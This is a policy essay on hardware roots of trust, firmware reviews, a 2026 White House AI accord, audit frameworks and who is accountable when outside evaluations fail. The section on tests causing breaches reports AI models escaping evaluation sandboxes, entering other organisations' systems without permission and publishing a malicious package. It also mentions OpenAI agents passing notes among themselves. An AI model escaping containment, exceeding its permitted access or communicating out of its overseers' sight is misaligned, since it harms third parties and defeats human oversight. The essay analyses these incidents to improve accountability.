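Chip makers have traditionally designed their own roots of trust and kept the details secret. Caliptra is a shared alternative. Its four founders announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, where makers and large buyers of data-centre equipment publish common designs. A chip maker builds the Caliptra block into its own chip, and anyone can read the block's circuit design and firmware.

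When the chip starts, the block uses its secret *s* and the fingerprint *m* of the firmware it is about to run to compute a new value:

*k* = *f*(*s*, *m*)

The function *f* is one-way, so nobody can work back from *k* to the secret. The block derives its signing key from *k*. Altering the firmware changes *m*, which changes *k* and the signing key, so the chip can no longer sign as though it were running the approved version.

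Publishing the design lets outsiders look for mistakes before millions of chips contain them. If enough chip makers adopt the design, it could also spare developers some of the work of building a separate checking system for every cloud they rent from. But Caliptra covers only one part of a chip, and it would not have stopped Rowhammer or TEE.fail, which exploit memory outside that part. The chip maker also still arranges how the secret gets into the chip, so the hospital and the developer have to trust the chip maker much as they did before.

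### How a firmware review proceeds

The Open Compute Project's other programme, S.A.F.E., deals with the rest of the firmware. The name stands for Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement, and the programme began in 2023 with support from Google and Microsoft. A review usually goes like this:

1. The device maker chooses a review firm that the Open Compute Project has approved, agrees on the scope and pays for the work.
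2. The reviewers read the source code under a confidentiality agreement. They concentrate on places where a mistake would be serious, such as the startup checks and the update process.
3. They report flaws privately to the maker, which can fix them before the reviewers look again.
4. The reviewers write a short report, sign it cryptographically and publish it.
5. A buyer computes the fingerprint of the firmware on its own machines and compares it with the one in the report.

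The public report identifies the reviewer, the product, the firmware version and the scope. It also lists each flaw that the maker had not fixed, with a severity score. A cloud platform can learn from it that a competent outsider has read this exact firmware, and which problems remained. The report omits flaws that the maker fixed during the review, so a report with no flaws listed could mean that the firmware was carefully written or that it was hurriedly repaired.

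If ten cloud platforms each need the firmware of the same 50 devices reviewed, sharing reports cuts the number of reviews from 500 to 50. But every update has a new fingerprint, which the old report doesn't cover. An operator may then have to choose between reviewed firmware with a known flaw and a fix that no outsider has read. The operator should normally install the fix, and the maker should pay for a quick review of what changed.

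A firmware review would also have missed some of the worst recent problems, including flaws in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which is not firmware, and GPUThor, which exploits the memory itself.

Caliptra and S.A.F.E. are voluntary for chip makers, but a platform that buys thousands of accelerators can make a current report a condition of purchase. A hospital buying one AI appliance lacks that bargaining power, though it can read the public report.

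### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four steps for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
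2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The last two steps address a weakness OpenAI had shown before the attack on Hugging Face. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. An auditor with direct access to the board would have given those warnings another way to reach it.

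The accord does much less to divide work between companies. Its text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". That could include chips, but all four steps concern models, and none mentions firmware, drivers or tenant isolation. Signing it therefore adds little to Nvidia's duties as a chip maker. It may not add much to Nvidia's duties as a model developer either, because the company said in 2025 that it was not developing frontier models.

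The list of signatories also leaves gaps. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Two of the largest cloud platforms and Nvidia's main rival in accelerators have therefore promised nothing under the accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that far more companies deploy frontier models than train them, and that it is unclear whether deployers will follow the accord. Read literally, the accord might require a hospital that deploys a chatbot to have its own auditor and board committee.

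The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, the steps may later become law. Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the problem as more or less solved. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive statements by companies, so a signatory that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might face a claim for misleading consumers. Nobody has brought such a claim over the accord, and a promise so general would be hard to enforce.

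In December the companies agreed that each would form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. An auditor may therefore start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against. A good auditor can still begin by recording what controls exist, but the first reports will be hard to compare.

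The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so audit results will be difficult to compare. None of the four steps requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so the hospital might never see a report about the model it uses.

The signatories plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and develop standards for audits, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian news report. Two of the six signatories, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX), were not on the Forum's 2025 list of members, so unless they have since joined, they would be coordinating through a body they don't belong to.

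### Three different things to evaluate

"Independent evaluation" can refer to three quite different jobs, which usually go to different firms.

| Job | What the evaluator examines | What it leaves out for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Its answers and actions under chosen conditions | Whether the host runs the same model, and whether anyone acts on warnings |
| Auditing a company's controls | Policies, access records, and how staff handled a sample of alerts | Whether the medical advice is any good, and whether the chip can resist an attack |
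| Reviewing or certifying hardware | Circuit designs, firmware and resistance to tampering | What the model does, and whether the cloud platform installed the approved firmware |

Recent evaluations show these limits. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents left out the company's product safeguards, and NCC Group's review of Google's confidential system left out the AMD platform. NCC Group also does S.A.F.E. reviews, so one firm can have several of the necessary skills. But a client normally pays for one job at a time and can give an auditor access only to what it controls, so a model developer can't provide the source code of Nvidia's firmware.

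The published guidance has the same boundaries. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outsiders can check a developer's tests of a model's capabilities and its measures for reducing risk. These outsiders can confirm the developer's claims, use independent methods or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum presents these as its members' current practices and acknowledges that no prescribed standards existed at the time.

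### Reports like those for cloud services

Wickey Wang's rival framework, published by Security Boulevard, is modeled on SOC 2 reports. In a Type I report, the auditor considers whether a company's controls are well designed on a given date. In a Type II report, the auditor also checks whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. Wang would require model developers to produce something like a Type II report.

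The longer period matters because OpenAI could have shown an auditor a team that received alerts and a procedure for handling them on a single day, but an auditor who followed a sample of alerts through May and June might have discovered that nobody stopped the tests.

The new reports could also repeat the present gaps, because SOC 2 lets a company exclude its suppliers' controls, which auditors call carving them out, and refer readers to the suppliers' own reports. The software company could carve out the model developer, which carves out the cloud platform, which carves out the chip maker. The hospital would have to collect all the reports and check that each supplier does what its customer assumes it does. Wang's four layers run from the model developer to the teams that set up AI inside an organisation. None is specifically for cloud platforms or chip makers, so the proposal needs at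 least one more layer.

The leak through an unpatched driver, described earlier, can still happen when every evaluator does honest work. The model passes its safety tests because nothing is wrong with it. The developer's auditor has excluded the cloud platform from the audit. The chip maker's reviewers approve the new driver, which does fix the flaw. The platform's auditor checks 40 servers, but not the one that holds the hospital's records.

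A reviewer could be paid to trace a single service from the hospital's application down to the chip, checking only the places where one company relies on another. The reviewer would not have to repeat the other evaluations, but would need permission from every company in the chain. The hospital could get that permission only if each contract provided for passing the request to the next company.

### Evaluators inside the company, and audits required by law

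Most outside testers get a nearly finished model for a limited time. Embedded evaluators would instead work inside the developer and follow its training and testing as they happen. Amodei proposed this for the whole industry in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to it regardless of what others did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator might well have noticed the notes that OpenAI's agents began leaving one another in May, but it might not have been able to stop the tests. The value of both pledges will depend on what evaluators are allowed to see, whether they can take a concern to the board, and whether they can publish it if the board does nothing. An evaluator without those rights would be in much the same position as the internal team that spotted the problem but was not listened to.

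Illinois has gone further and requires safety audits by law. California created a process for validating AI auditors in October 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent evaluation. A legal requirement makes it harder for a developer to cancel an audit when a launch is late, but it doesn't make the audit broad enough. These laws mainly cover developers, so an auditor can satisfy them without examining the cloud platform's driver updates or the chip maker's firmware.

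### When the test causes the breach

Outside evaluation has also caused harm. In 2026, models from several developers got out of tests and reached real companies. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got onto the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Anadolu Agency reported in July that one of the models had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that the package had run on 15 systems. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents.

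All three developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Its information-sharing agreement had been in place for more than a year but did not prevent similar accidents at three of its six members, though it may have helped them afterwards.

Meta blamed its incident on its testing partner Irregular, the former Pattern Labs. If Meta is right, the mistake happened in a company that none of the responsibility frameworks treats as a party in its own right. If Meta is wrong, it has found one more supplier to point to. Either way, a developer and its evaluator need to settle several duties before a test starts. One reasonable division would be:

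| Duty | Accountable party | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the test machines off the internet | Whoever runs those machines | It controls the network settings and can check them |
| Remove impossible or ambiguous tasks | Whoever selected the tasks | It can try them first |
| Disclose which safeguards are off and how earlier versions misbehaved | The model developer | Nobody else knows |
| Watch the test and stop it | Whoever runs the machines | It can cut the connection fastest |
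| Warn any company that the model reaches | The model developer | It can examine what its model did and check for other cases |

In its July tests, OpenAI would have been accountable for every duty in the table. When an outside evaluator runs the machines, at least two of the duties move to it, and a cloud platform could take on one if it supplies a ready-made sandbox. The contract should specify who holds each duty and require insurance, because a small testing firm may not be able to pay for the damage. A company whose servers a model breaks into has no contract with the developer or the evaluator, and it shouldn't have to wait while they argue over who is liable. The developer should compensate the victim first and recover the money from the evaluator later.

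These incidents are a good reason to test a sandbox before putting a capable hacking model in it, but not to abandon outside testing. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began in tests that OpenAI ran itself, so keeping the work in-house would not have been safer.

### Who pays the evaluator, and what may it see?

An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, and may also have a reason to recommend more evaluation. Irregular's employees helped write the AI security agenda by Gekker and colleagues, which ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells such audits, helped design the research and could profit if companies adopt the recommendations. RAND specifically asked the independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured anyone with a conflict of interest.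 Vendors are not usually this open, but the conflict is still a reason to give the ranking a little less weight.

Investors find financial audits useful even though companies pay their own auditors, but financial auditing has detailed standards, regulators who inspect auditors, and investors who can sue. AI auditing has few of these so far. California's validation process might supply one of them. A simpler protection would be to appoint an auditor for a fixed term of several years, so that the developer can't dismiss the auditor after one bad report.

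A second problem is that giving evaluators more access makes them more valuable targets for thieves. An embedded evaluator who could copy model weights would be another insider to guard against, and a firmware reviewer holds source code that an attacker would want. Developers and chip makers sometimes use this danger to justify giving outsiders very little access.

Much of this conflict can be avoided. An evaluator can work on the developer's premises, query the model without being able to copy it, and read logs without being able to change them. S.A.F.E. already shows how a chip maker can disclose its source code to a few reviewers and publish only a short result. Conflicts over publication are harder to resolve. A developer can fairly remove a password or an unpatched flaw from a report, but the evaluator should be able to say publicly that something important is missing, as METR could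 after the Hugging Face attack.

### Can outsiders afford to check?

Good evaluation takes skilled people and a lot of computing time. Large developers can easily afford both, but universities, which have less commercial reason to please them, often can't. Nvidia's support for UK research could help. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia will give US$250 million worth of time on advanced computers over five years. Researchers at the University of Oxford, University College London and other institutions will study safeguards and ways to control agents.

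That is $50 million a year. If an hour on one accelerator costs $2.50, which is only an illustrative price, it would buy

50,000,000 / 2.50 = 20 million hours

or about 2,300 accelerators running all year. That is far fewer than a leading developer uses for one model, so the researchers could not train anything comparable. They could, however, run large experiments on open models, which is probably more useful for studying safeguards.

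Researchers who accept the gift still depend on Nvidia, which is a problem particularly if they want to test OpenShell or compare Nvidia's chips with a competitor's. Nvidia could address this by letting the universities or a public funding body allocate the computing time, and by promising not to review results before publication. The gift also does not pay salaries or provide access to closed models.

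For smaller companies, the expense of repeated audits may be a bigger obstacle. The hospital's software supplier might have to answer a different questionnaire from every hospital it serves. Shared reports would help for the same reason they help with firmware. Regulators could also require the most demanding audits only from frontier developers and large cloud platforms, and let everyone further down the chain rely on the results.

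### When does cooperation become collusion?

The groups that might close the gaps are made up largely of competitors, and competition law limits what competitors can agree to. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns like those in the existing lawsuits over "pacing" AI development.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to. US courts generally treat agreements to restrict output harshly, and a promise by rivals to delay their models could look like one. Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of a technical standard, such as a common format for attestation or a rule for isolating test machines. They usually do the same when companies exchange reports of flaws, provided the companies don't also exchange prices or launch dates. Most of the work the hospital needs from these bodies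 is of these two less risky kinds.

Standards can still favour whoever writes them. If the accord's signatories decided that a safe data centre needs a monitor on a separate chip, Nvidia could benefit because it already sells one. AMD did not sign the accord, so it would not take part in that decision. A cloud platform that uses its own accelerators might fail the standard even if it isolated agents equally well in another way. The companies could reduce this risk by publishing drafts, including rival chip makers and cloud platforms in the discussions, and defining the protection a system must achieve without naming a product.
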